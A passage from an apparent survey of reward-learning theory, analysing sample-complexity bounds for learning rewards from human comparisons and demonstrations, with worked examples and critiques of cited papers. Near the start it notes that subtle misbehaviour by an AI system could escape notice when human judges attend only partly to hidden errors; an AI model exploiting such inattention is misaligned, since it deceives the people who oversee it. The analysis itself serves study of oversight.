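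Limited attention can also reduce what a comparison reveals. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a judge who notices only part of a difference, so the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula is multiplied by an attention factor $a$. Each answer then gives $a^2p(1-p)$ of information about the true gap, which is at most $a^2/4$. A judge with a tenth of the attention therefore needs about a hundred times as many answers to show which of two close options is better.

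More answers don't help if the learner doesn't know $a$. Suppose one of two reports contains a serious but well-hidden error, so that the true gap is 5 but the attention factor $a$ is 0.1. People then choose the sound report 62% of the time, the same rate as with full attention and a gap of 0.5. Xing calls such a comparison "hard because hidden" rather than "hard because close", and argues that these are the cases where subtle misbehaviour by an AI system would escape notice. An expert's carefully written reports provide some evidence in these cases that an inattentive judge's choices don't.

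### Learning without a formula for choice

Everything so far in this section relies on the exponential choice rule. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) handles both comparisons and demonstrations without it. Its method turns each dataset into linear inequalities and keeps every reward that satisfies them.

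For demonstrations, the inequalities come from a standard way of writing planning as a linear program. The planner chooses how often to take each action in each state to maximise total reward, subject to how the environment moves between states. Linear programming theory gives a test for whether the expert's frequencies are the best possible. We must be able to assign each state a value so that no action's reward plus the discounted value of what follows exceeds the value of the state where it is taken, and the value at the start equals what the expert earns. Kim, Zhang and colleagues replace the expert's frequencies and the environment's rules with estimates from $N$ recorded runs, and loosen the inequalities to allow for estimation error.

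Their main theorem bounds how far the expert can fall short of other policies under any reward that passes. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, the shortfall is at most

$$\varepsilon_g+(1+B)\gamma^H+\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac1\delta}+B\sqrt{\frac{2SA}{N}\ln\frac2\delta}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\varepsilon_g$ is a tolerance the user sets. A rival policy may take any action in any state at most $B$ times as often as the expert does. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the shortfall is a weighted average per step, so it can't exceed 2.

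For 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $B=10$ and runs of 200 steps, reducing the bound to 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 2 million demonstrations. The paper's experiments use runs of 20 steps. At that length, the second term alone is 3.9, so the bound is vacuous for any number of demonstrations.

The theorem's guarantee also makes sense only for rival policies that keep to actions the expert sometimes takes, although as printed it covers policies that take other actions too. The method gives a reward of 0 to any action missing from the data. If an expert always takes the same one of two actions, a reward of −1 for that action passes the test, and the other action then has the higher reward.

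For comparisons, each answer becomes one inequality, which requires the total reward of the preferred run to be no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon_r$ below that of the other. The second theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chance that a new answer breaks this rule is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N_q}\ln\frac1\delta},$$

where $N_q$ is the number of comparisons. That would mean about 600 comparisons are enough to keep the chance below 5%, no matter how many rewards are unknown. This can hold only for a reward fixed before anyone looks at the answers. If people compare 600 pairs of items and no item appears twice, some reward will fit all the answers perfectly and still be useless for new items. For a reward chosen to fit the data, standard learning theory brings back a dependence on the number of unknown weights.

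Without a choice rule, the linear program also can't use how often each run is preferred. Suppose the vacuum's owner prefers the kitchen run to the hall run in 19 comparisons out of 20. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this suggests a gap of about 3. In the linear program, the 19 answers give the same inequality 19 times, and the one opposite answer limits the gap to at most $\varepsilon_r$, so a 19-to-1 split has the same effect as a 1-to-1 split.

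In return, the method works for people whose choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Kim, Zhang and colleagues simulated judges who always prefer the better run, and their method's error fell faster than the error of Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method. This test suits inequalities particularly well, because error-free judges never contradict each other.

A learner can also combine the two lists of inequalities. Demonstrations alone never rule out a reward of zero everywhere, but a comparison does if the judge can say that one run is better by at least a specific amount.

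### What each kind of data rules out

Lazzati and Metelli use the same idea for a wider range of data. Each piece of feedback confines the true reward to a set, and several pieces together confine it to the overlap. In the robot's flat, with the hall's reward at 1 and moving worth 0, only the kitchen's reward is unknown:

| Feedback | What it implies for the kitchen's reward |
|---|---|
| Demonstration by an optimal owner | At least 1.5 |
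| Error-free preference for the kitchen run over the hall run | At least 1.5 |
| Error-free preference for the kitchen run over vacuuming the hall once and then the kitchen once | At least 1 |
| Demonstration by the flatmate, who loses at most 4 | At most 3.5 |
| Bradley–Terry preference for the kitchen run over the hall run, known to hold 95.3% of the time | 3 |

An optimal demonstration implies that the chosen run is at least as good as every other run, so it includes the most informative of those comparisons. To collect that comparison directly, someone has to choose the right alternative to show.

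Lazzati and Metelli measure how much the remaining uncertainty matters for a given purpose by the smallest worst-case loss, which they call the "uninformativeness" of the feedback. In the old flat, the owner's demonstration has an uninformativeness of 0 because the same plan is best for every reward that fits it.

If the robot moves to a flat with a corridor, reaching the kitchen takes two steps. The robot can earn 3 by staying in the hall, or it can go to the kitchen, vacuum once and earn whatever the kitchen is worth. The owner's demonstration alone shows only that the kitchen is worth at least 1.5. The safest plan is then always to go there, which could earn up to 1.5 less than the best plan. The flatmate's demonstration also shows that the kitchen is worth at most 3.5. With both demonstrations, the safest plan is to go there with probability 1/4, which limits the average loss to 0.375.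 Knowing that the owner prefers the kitchen run 95.3% of the time would reduce the possible loss to 0. A thousand more demonstrations by the optimal owner in the old flat wouldn't reduce it at all.

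## How easy data, chosen queries and a wrong model of the human change the bounds

The minimax bounds describe problems that get harder as the dataset grows. The proof of the lower bound for a fixed set of comparisons sets the gap between the two best answers to about the size of the remaining noise. The gap between two real answers is fixed, so a learner rarely picks the wrong one once the noise is well below that gap.

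Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers to a prompt and gives the one that won most of $n$ comparisons. If the true reward gap between them is 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong pick to $e^{-0.107n}$. After 100 comparisons the expected loss is below 0.00003, and every 22 further comparisons cut the bound tenfold. Smaller gaps can produce larger losses. With 100 comparisons, the expected loss is largest at a gap of about 0.15, where it is 0.034. With 10,000 comparisons, a hundred times as many, this worst-case loss falls only tenfold, to 0.0034, at a gap of about 0.015.

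### A clear winner for every prompt

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the loss also falls exponentially for linear rewards, where a learner has to infer some gaps from comparisons of other answers. Their method, RL-LOW, first turns the win rate of each compared pair into a reward gap by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula. To estimate the gap between two other answers, it writes the difference in their features as a weighted sum of the differences in the compared pairs, then adds up the measured gaps with the same weights. Several sets of weights may work, so it takes the one with the smallest

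$$v=\sum_j\frac{u_j^2}{N_j},$$

where $u_j$ is the weight on pair $j$ and $N_j$ is that pair's share of the comparisons. This number measures how noisy the inferred gap is. The difficulty of the whole problem is then

$$h=\max\frac{v}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much worse an answer is than the best one for its prompt, and the maximum runs over all prompts and all answers except the best. For large enough $n$, the expected loss is at most $e^{-n/(Ch)}$.

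The earlier example with invented citations and greetings shows how gaps and coverage trade off. Suppose 99% of the comparisons are between A and B, and 1% are between B and C. The best answer, D, is only 0.1 better than C, but nearly every comparison measures the greeting weight that separates them, so $v/\Delta^2$ is about 101. D is 1.0 better than A, but only 1% of comparisons measure the citation weight, so $v/\Delta^2$ is 100. The two values are nearly equal because a gap ten times as large makes up for having about a hundredth of the coverage. In the original version of the example, people compared B with C only once however large $n$ was, so the difficulty $h$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound never falls.

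Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound of the same exponential form for problems in which one wrong answer is clearly the hardest to rule out. For each such problem there is another with the same data and similar difficulty, and no method can do much better than $e^{-n/(C'h)}$ on both. If the compared pairs leave out a direction that matters for some choice, every method has some problem on which its loss does not go to zero.

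The constant $C$ depends on the assumed limit on rewards, so the exponential bound doesn't remove the problem of large reward ranges.

A chatbot would also be unlikely to have enough data to reach the exponential stage, because the single hardest prompt determines $h$. If 10,000 prompts have gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest is about 0.0001. With $v=1$, this makes $h$ about 100 million. But a mistake on that prompt causes a loss of only 0.0001, so it hardly matters. The number of prompts with small gaps matters more for the average loss.

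### Mostly clear preferences

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, allow some preferences to be nearly even. Their margin condition limits how often this happens: the best answer's chance of beating a given rival is within $t$ of one half on at most a share $c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ of prompts. A larger $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, means clearer preferences. If $c$ is set so that the share is 100% at $t=0.5$, the best answer can win less than 60% of the time on up to 20% of prompts when $\alpha=0.5$, but on only up to 0.16% when $\alpha=0.8$.

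Let $E$ be the squared error of the estimated rewards, added up over the answers to a prompt and averaged over prompts. Luo and colleagues prove that a greedy policy loses at most a constant times

$$E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}.$$

The exponent rises from 1/3 with no margin condition towards 1 when almost every preference is clear. Close calls are rare, and a wrong pick on one does little harm. On the other prompts, a wrong pick requires a large error, and $E$ limits how many large errors there can be.

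The gain is smaller than these exponents suggest. The earlier limit on a greedy policy's loss, which adds the errors on its chosen answer and on the best one, already gives a bound of order $E^{1/2}$ without any margin condition. The theorem therefore improves on it only when $\alpha$ is above 0.5. A more careful version of the same argument limits the loss on each prompt by the error that caused it, and gives an exponent of $1/(2-\alpha)$. Clear preferences therefore improve the exponent from 1/2 to at most 1.

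For neural networks, $E$ shrinks slowly. If the reward is a smooth function of $d$ inputs, with smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of times it can be differentiated), the bound on $E$ is of order $N^{-s/(d+2s)}$ for $N$ comparisons. With ten inputs and $s=2$, this is $N^{-1/7}$. Halving the policy's loss takes about 128 times the data even when nearly all preferences are clear, and about 16,000 times at $\alpha=0.5$ under Luo and colleagues' theorem. With 4,096 inputs the rate is $N^{-1/2050}$, which is too slow to be useful for any real dataset. If large reward models learn from realistic amounts of data, their rewards must have much more structure than smoothness alone. The theorem also requires that people have compared the possible answers reasonably often, which is realistic for a short list of actions but not for every possible paragraph.

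Luo and colleagues tested the effect of unclear labels on a simulated reward with ten inputs, two actions and 16,384 training comparisons. They replaced the choice probabilities for between 10% and 80% of the training and validation data with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. The loss became larger and more variable as they replaced more of the data. Because the new probabilities were unrelated to the true rewards, the experiment shows that nearly random labels do harm, but it doesn't directly show that large reward gaps help.

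### Ranking is easier than measuring

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that near-certain answers carry little information, because that finding concerned the size of a gap, while a policy often needs only its sign. For a single pair of answers, the table compares the number of judgements needed for the majority to be right at least 95% of the time with the earlier count for measuring the gap to within 0.1.

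| True gap | Better answer wins | To find the better answer | To measure the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 | about 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 509 |
| 3 | 95% | 1 | 2,214 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 | about 15,000 |

A larger gap makes the first task easier and the second harder. This also holds when the learner doesn't know the gap in advance, though it then needs a few more judgements before it can be confident.

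Ranking needs so little data because people compare the options directly. If they have compared A and C only with B, and both nearly always beat B, the learner has to measure the large gap between each option and B to find out whether A is better than C. It also needs the sizes of gaps to weigh one feature against another, or a safe option against a risky one.

### A penalty that makes errors cheaper

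A penalty for leaving the starting model can also change the rate. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, use the usual RLHF objective, in which $\beta$ again multiplies the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the best policy under this objective and $\hat\pi$ the policy the learner finds. The learner's loss, with the penalty included, is exactly

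$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

As with the entropy bonus for a noisy expert, the loss from a small error in the reward is roughly proportional to the square of that error, whereas a greedy policy's loss can be as large as the error itself. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the starting model, and $\beta=0.1$. The learner loses 0.011 if it misjudges the gap between them by 0.1, and 0.000125 if it misjudges the gap by 0.01.

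Since the squared error in the weights shrinks as $1/n$, the penalised loss can shrink as $1/n$ too, and the number of comparisons grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. In their 2024 paper *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

$$\min\left(\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},\ \frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

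where $N$ is the number of candidate rewards that differ noticeably. The first term is the smaller one when $\beta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, so the faster rate requires a penalty that is strong compared with the loss the developer will accept. With $\log N=10$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two terms are 10,000 and 100,000.

Real training can meet this condition. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for $\beta$. But the fast rate is for convergence to $\pi_\beta$, which may not be a good policy. Suppose the best of 1,000 answers has a reward 0.5 higher than each of the others, and all are equally likely under the starting model. With $\beta=0.1$, $\pi_\beta$ gives the best answer only 13% of the time. With $\beta=0.05$, this rises to 96%, but the first term of the lower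 bound doubles.

Coverage can also be a problem. Cho and Sun assume that no candidate policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the starting model does. For rewards between −1 and 1, the general limit on this ratio for $\pi_\beta$ is $e^{2/\beta}$, or about 485 million at $\beta=0.1$. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because fine-tuning usually refines a model that is already good.

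Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study how many prompts training needs for the same objective when the true reward is known. They use algorithmic stability, which means that replacing one training prompt barely changes the policy's score on any prompt. This limits how much worse the policy can do on new prompts than on the training set. Their bound on the loss is of order $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts, not human judgements.

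The bound requires the training prompts to cover nearly all the feature directions that new prompts will use, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Li and colleagues call the bound dimension-free because the dimension $d$ doesn't appear in it, but its constant contains the reciprocal of the smallest variance in any direction the prompts cover. Feature vectors have limited length, so if they vary in $k$ directions, the smallest variance is at most a constant divided by $k$. The bound therefore grows with $k$ at least as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

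The theory requires $n^2$ ordinary gradient steps to reach the $1/\sqrt n$ rate if each step uses all the prompts, and $n^4$ if each uses one. For 10,000 prompts, that is $10^8$ and $10^{16}$ steps, respectively. The theorem gives a reason to expect that a policy trained on some prompts will do well on others, but it doesn't show how many comparisons it would take to learn the reward.

### Fresh comparisons of the policy's own answers

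If the starting model rarely gives good answers, comparing its outputs gives little information about good answers. If the best answer has a probability of one in a thousand, someone would have to judge about 50,000 random pairs to compare it with another answer 100 times. If a first round of training raises that probability to 10%, comparing it with other answers another 100 times takes only about 560 pairs drawn from the new policy.

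Kim and colleagues analyse this effect for DPO. Their learner samples pairs from its current policy, gets them labelled, trains on them and repeats. They measure $\varepsilon$ as the error in the policy's weights, and $C$ as the worst coverage of the target policy by any policy within the allowed distance $R$. With $\beta$ of order $1/R$, their bounds on the total number of comparisons are of order

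$$\text{fixed data: }\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{fresh data: }\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\ln\frac R\varepsilon\right).$$

The first is a lower bound for any method that samples only from the starting model, and the second is enough for DPO with fresh data, up to logarithmic factors. With $C=10{,}000$ and $R=10$, they come to a million and about 46,000 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, and to 100 million and one million at $\varepsilon=0.01$. Kim and colleagues describe the difference as an exponential separation, because the extra factor on $C$ is $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Both totals grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The second total is smaller because poor coverage adds to the data needed once per round, rather than with every gain in accuracy.

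The first round still needs on the order of $C$ comparisons, and $C$ can grow exponentially with $R$. The constants in the proof are also very large. With ten features, $\beta R=1$ and an error that halves each round, each round needs more than $10^6\,C$ comparisons.

Kim and colleagues propose another method that avoids $C$. Half of its pairs come from the current policy, and the other half from a fixed design that spreads comparisons over all the feature directions. Two rounds are then enough, each with about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. But the method requires computing a suitable set of responses for every prompt before training starts.

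In these experiments, reward models supplied the labels. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, corrected for length. Three rounds of DPO with fresh pairs raised the score to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, while three passes over fixed data reached 41.3%. Fresh data gave the better final model, but each round used new labels, so the comparison doesn't show that fresh data needs fewer labels for the same quality. In a second experiment, on summarisation, the model trained on fixed data got worse after the first pass, while the one trained on fresh pairs kept improving. The fresh-pair method again used more labels, with five sets compared with one for the fixed-data method.

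### Letting the learner choose the pairs

A learner can also choose which existing pairs people judge. Standard experimental designs aim to reduce uncertainty everywhere, for example by minimising the largest uncertainty about any pair's reward gap (G-optimal design). Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that this wastes judgements if the goal is only to predict which response people prefer. If the plausible gaps for one pair run from 2 to 6, the first response is clearly better, so further judgements of that pair are unnecessary. A pair with plausible gaps from −0.2 to 0.3 has less uncertainty but needs more judgements, because either response could be better.

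Their design therefore divides each pair's uncertainty by its gap. Let $x$ be the difference in features for a pair and $\theta^\star$ the true weights. If a share $\lambda_x$ of the judgements goes to each pair, the information per judgement is

$$M(\lambda)=\sum_x\lambda_x\,p_x(1-p_x)\,xx^\top,$$

and the difficulty of the problem is

$$\rho^\star=\min_\lambda\max_x\frac{x^\top M(\lambda)^{-1}x}{(\theta^\star\cdot x)^2}.$$

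The learner doesn't know the true weights, so it works in rounds. A warm-up gives it a rough estimate. In each later round it drops the pairs whose estimated gaps are clearly above or below zero, designs new queries for the rest and halves the size of gap it can detect. At the end, it repeats all the queries from these rounds and fits the final reward to the new answers alone, because the confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of queries doesn't depend on the answers.

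The number of judgements is at most a constant times $\rho^\star$ times logarithmic factors, plus terms for the warm-up and for keeping the estimates stable. These terms can dominate the bound. With ten pairs that share no features, gaps of at most 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the warm-up formula alone gives about 1.9 million judgements.

Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler greedy rule, which always queries the pair whose confidence interval extends furthest past zero on its shorter side. In one example, $d$ pairs share no features, and all have a gap of 1 except one, whose gap is a small $\varepsilon$. A G-optimal method spreads its queries almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ judgements, while the greedy rule needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhao and Jun report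 that their methods also used labels more efficiently than existing ones on real preference datasets. The greedy rule has no guarantee outside this example.

Their lower bound shows that $\rho^\star$ is close to the right measure when gaps are moderate, but not when they are large. For a single pair with a gap of 1, $\rho^\star$ is 5.1 and the corresponding quantity in the lower bound is 9.0. For a gap of 10, $\rho^\star$ rises to about 220, while the lower bound's quantity falls to 1.4. The design finds the sign of a gap by measuring the gap, so it can use many judgements on pairs that one answer would almost certainly settle.

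Luo and colleagues favour pairs with a clear preference, while Zhao and Jun have labellers compare close pairs, because their goals differ. Zhao and Jun want every pair in the right order, so the closest pairs need the most judgements. A policy only has to choose good answers. If it picks the worse of two answers whose rewards differ by 0.01, it loses 0.01 in reward, so further judgements are more useful on other pairs.

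Developers can also select pairs without a formal design, by sampling $N$ answers and comparing the ones a reward model scores highest and lowest. Suppose the answers' rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the model ranks them correctly and only the scale of the reward is unknown. Comparing two random answers gives about 0.20 units of information about the scale. Comparing the best and worst of 8 gives about 0.37, but with 64 answers the choice is so obvious that the figure drops to about 0.21. This selection also doesn't add variety in features that the reward model ignores.

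### When people don't follow the model

All these savings assume that the learner knows how people choose. Suppose one answer has a reward 2 higher than another, so an attentive person prefers it 88% of the time, but one judgement in five is a random click. The better answer is then chosen 80.5% of the time. A learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model would estimate the gap as 1.42 even with unlimited data, an error of 0.58. The typical error is 0.64 with 100 comparisons and 0.58 with 10,000, where nearly all of it comes from the wrong model.

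The learner still picks the better answer, but the error can matter in other decisions because random clicks shrink its estimates of large gaps more than small ones. Suppose it has compared each outcome only with one worth 0. It then values an outcome worth 5 at 2.14 and an outcome worth 2 at 1.42. If it can choose between 2 for certain and an even chance of 5 or 0, the gamble is worth 2.5 on average, but the learner values it at 1.07. It takes the safe option and loses 0.5 on average, however many comparisons it has.

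A consistent bias can make more data harmful. Suppose answer A is 0.5 better than answer B, but B is longer and labellers treat the extra length as worth 1. They prefer B 62% of the time, so a learner that follows a single comparison loses 0.31 on average. If it instead follows the majority of 101 comparisons, it picks B more than 99% of the time and loses almost 0.50 on average.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes in the model of the human are harmless when learning from demonstrations. Getting the amount of noise wrong is harmless because it only rescales the learned reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

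The learner can also be wrong about the exact shape of the noise and still find the best policy. A learner that assumes the simple noisy expert, who values each action as if every later step will go perfectly, ranks the actions in each state by how often the expert takes them. As long as the expert takes the best action more often than any other, the learned reward has the same best policy as the true one in that environment. Random clicks by the demonstrator would therefore not change the best policy there, but they could still distort the ranking of other policies, or the best policy in a new environment.

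Mistakes about the discount factor or how the environment works are much more serious. Demonstrations don't determine the potential shaping in the reward, so a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 may add $0.95\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward without changing how well it fits. If the true discount factor is 0.96, this addition gives $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ less reward for arriving in $s'$ than harmless shaping would. If the kitchen's potential is 1,000, each arrival there earns 10 less. Demonstrations don't limit the size of the potential, so even a tiny mistake in the discount factor can lead to a reward with the wrong best policy.

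Fixing the reward of one action in each state would remove this freedom, but the wrong discount factor would still distort the other rewards. If an owner values a reward of 10 at 9 because it arrives one step later, a learner that assumes no discounting will infer a reward of 9. In their 2024 sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate measure how far the learned reward can be from the true one and conclude that very mild mistakes in the model of the demonstrator can cause very large errors in the reward.

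## Experiments with demonstrations, comparisons and both

In simulation, a robot that sees one good demonstration can then learn a reward from far fewer comparisons. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues found this in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) with DemPref, which roughly estimates the reward from demonstrations and then refines the estimate with comparisons. Later experiments are less clear about whether combining the two works better than demonstrations alone, and many of them use simulated people who answer exactly as the theory assumes.

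### A head start from one demonstration

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on driving along a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a target with a robot arm. In each task, the reward was a weighted sum of three or four known features. They chose the true weights themselves, so they could measure learning by the cosine similarity between the true and estimated weights, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. Simulated people gave zero, one or three demonstrations and then answered comparisons that the robot chose. Each setting ran eight times. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to reach the same similarity with and without a demonstration:

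| Task | After one demonstration | Without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing | 10 | 35 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 20 |

The first demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. That is far more than the 1.5 calculated earlier for a choice among three actions, but here each demonstration is a whole run, picked from a huge number of possible runs.

Further demonstrations helped less. Giving three instead of one sped up learning on the landing task, helped with driving only during the first ten comparisons, and slowed learning on the robot arm. Palan and colleagues blame poor demonstrations, since the arm is hard to control. DemPref's formula may also be partly responsible. It weights each candidate $w$ by

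$$\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\Phi(\xi)\big),$$

where $\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature totals in the demonstration and $\beta$ now measures how reliable the demonstrator is. For a noisy expert, this should be divided by the sum of the same expression over all the runs the person could have chosen. That sum depends on $w$, so leaving it out changes the answer.

In the robot vacuum's best run, the totals are 2 for vacuuming the kitchen, 0 for vacuuming the hall and 1 for moving. After many such demonstrations, the formula would put almost all the probability on weights proportional to 2, 0 and 1, which make moving worth more than vacuuming the hall. The cosine similarity with the true weights of 3, 1 and 0 would stay near 0.85, and comparisons would have to outweigh the demonstrations to correct the error.

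A demonstration can also serve as a standard for later comparisons. In a second version of DemPref, the person ranks the demonstration together with two new runs, and whichever ranks first becomes the standard in the next query. SE-POPO similarly keeps raising the standard of the opponent. Starting from a poor demonstration, ten of these queries matched about 20 ordinary ones on the landing task and far more than 25 on the driving task. The gains were smaller when the first demonstration was good. Ranking three runs also gives more information than comparing two, so the better standard may not explain the whole gain.

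In a separate test of rankings, Palan and colleagues found that ranking three runs worked as well as picking the best of five in their driving and landing simulations. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a full ranking of three equally good runs carries as much information as 2.3 comparisons, while picking the best of five carries as much as 1.6.

### Fifteen people and a robot arm

Fifteen people then used two systems to train a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a box. With one system, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard, and the robot inferred a reward by Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward. With the other, DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons. Each participant then watched the arm follow both learned rewards in a modified setting.

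Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred DemPref for future use (both p = 0.0201), but they didn't find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Many struggled with the keyboard controls, and the robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the target. In several cases, it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the box, which was closer to the robot in one of the test settings than in training. If the Bayesian IRL system used the formula above, the missing sum may have added to the problem.

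Palan and colleagues chose these amounts of data because a simulated person reached about the same accuracy with either system. In simulation, the last four demonstrations therefore helped about as much as 15 comparisons, or just under four comparisons per demonstration. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison, so people waited more than 11 minutes for all 15. Four demonstrations would have been quicker unless each took nearly three minutes. The study is good evidence that comparisons help when demonstrating is difficult, but it doesn't show which system makes better use of a person's time.

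### Why demonstrations should come first

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) argues that the robot should collect demonstrations before it asks for comparisons. Because the robot chooses the questions but not the demonstrations, it can use the demonstrations to ask better questions. For example, once a robot vacuum has seen its owner head for the kitchen, it can skip comparing the kitchen with the hall and ask how long a trip the kitchen is worth.

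Their Theorem 2 states that this order gives at least as much information about the weights as the reverse. It assumes that the formulas for how people demonstrate and compare are correct, that each answer depends only on the true weights and the runs shown, and that the demonstration would be the same before or after the questions. The last assumption could easily fail, since watching the robot's runs might teach someone how to control it.

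The proof compares the questions a robot would choose after seeing the demonstration with those it would choose before seeing it. For a single question, the result is immediate, because the robot picks the most informative question given everything it knows. The result also holds for a series of questions if the robot plans the whole series optimally. But DemPref only looks one question ahead, and the best next question isn't always the start of the best series. The printed proof doesn't address this gap, so it doesn't fully establish the theorem for the method in the paper.

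The theorem also requires the robot to choose questions by information gain,

$$I(w;q)=H(q)-\mathbb E_w\big[H(q\mid w)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer $q$, and the second is how uncertain the person's own choice would be if the robot knew the weights. A good question is therefore hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to answer. The 2019 user study used an older rule, volume removal, which considers only how unpredictable the answer is. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same run twice is an optimal question under that rule, although the answer reveals nothing. In their own user studies, participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005).

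They tested the order on four simulated tasks, with one demonstration, 15 comparisons and 100 runs per setting. The estimated weights were consistently closer to the true weights when the demonstration came first, but the difference was small. Leaving out the demonstration hurt the estimates much more than putting it last, especially during the first few comparisons. The demonstration was the best trajectory in a large precomputed set, so the experiment provides little evidence about which order is better when people demonstrate badly.

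### Fitting one reward to both

Chatbot developers also usually start with demonstrations, but they use them to train a starting model to copy human answers, then fit a reward model to comparisons alone. The demonstrations influence the final policy only through the starting model and the penalty for moving away from it.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, instead fit a single reward to both datasets. Leaving out discounting, they choose the weights $\theta$ that maximise

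$$w_1\,\mathbb E_{\text{demos}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(y_{\text{win}})-r_\theta(y_{\text{lose}})\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for the reward $r_\theta$, after a penalty of $\beta$ times the divergence from an initial policy. The number $w_1$ sets how much the demonstrations count, and setting it to zero gives ordinary RLHF. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward to fit both datasets.

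The information calculation for three actions suggests that fitting demonstrations and comparisons together can lower the variance of the worst-estimated reward gap. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, the variances before dividing by the total number of data points are 7.3 for the gap between best and middle, 12.6 for best and worst, and 12.9 for middle and worst. The largest variance is 15.2 with demonstrations alone and 14.8 with comparisons alone. However, the mixture estimates the gap between best and middle less precisely than demonstrations alone, and the gap between middle and worst less precisely than comparisons alone.

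This gain requires both kinds of data to imply the same reward, which depends on how noisy each is assumed to be. In the printed objective, the demonstration term depends on $r_\theta/\beta$, but the comparison term depends on $r_\theta$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the initial policy gives two answers equal probability, and a person chooses the better one 73% of the time in both demonstrations and comparisons. The comparisons then imply a reward gap of 1, while the demonstrations imply a gap of 0.1, and the fitted gap falls between the two however much data there is. Using $r_\theta/\beta$ in both terms, as the paper's derivation suggests, removes the conflict, but only if people choose the better answer as reliably in demonstrations as in comparisons.

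Li and colleagues report that joint training beat existing methods by large margins on language models and simulated robots, especially when one kind of data was much scarcer or worse than the other. Joint training should help most in those cases, because the larger or better dataset can make up for the other.

### Half of each

A joint fit to demonstrations also requires the learner to know which other runs the person could have chosen. LEOPARD, the method that Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) introduced in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, gets round this by treating each demonstration $\tau$ as a choice over all the runs $\tau_k$ that the robot itself has tried:

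$$P(\tau\text{ chosen})=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)}+\sum_k e^{R(\tau_k)}}.$$

If the demonstrations are ranked, the sum also includes the lower-ranked ones. The robot trains on the fitted reward, produces new runs and repeats the process eight times.

Brown and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks: running (Half Cheetah), walking on four legs (Ant), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and crossing a grid without falling off a cliff (Cliff Walking). They chose an amount of each kind of feedback that gave moderate results by itself, then used half of each amount in the mixture. The table gives the final true reward and its standard error over 16 runs. The last column is for a standard method that learns first from demonstrations and then from comparisons, using the best of four training settings.

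| Task | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Half of each, together | Half of each, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
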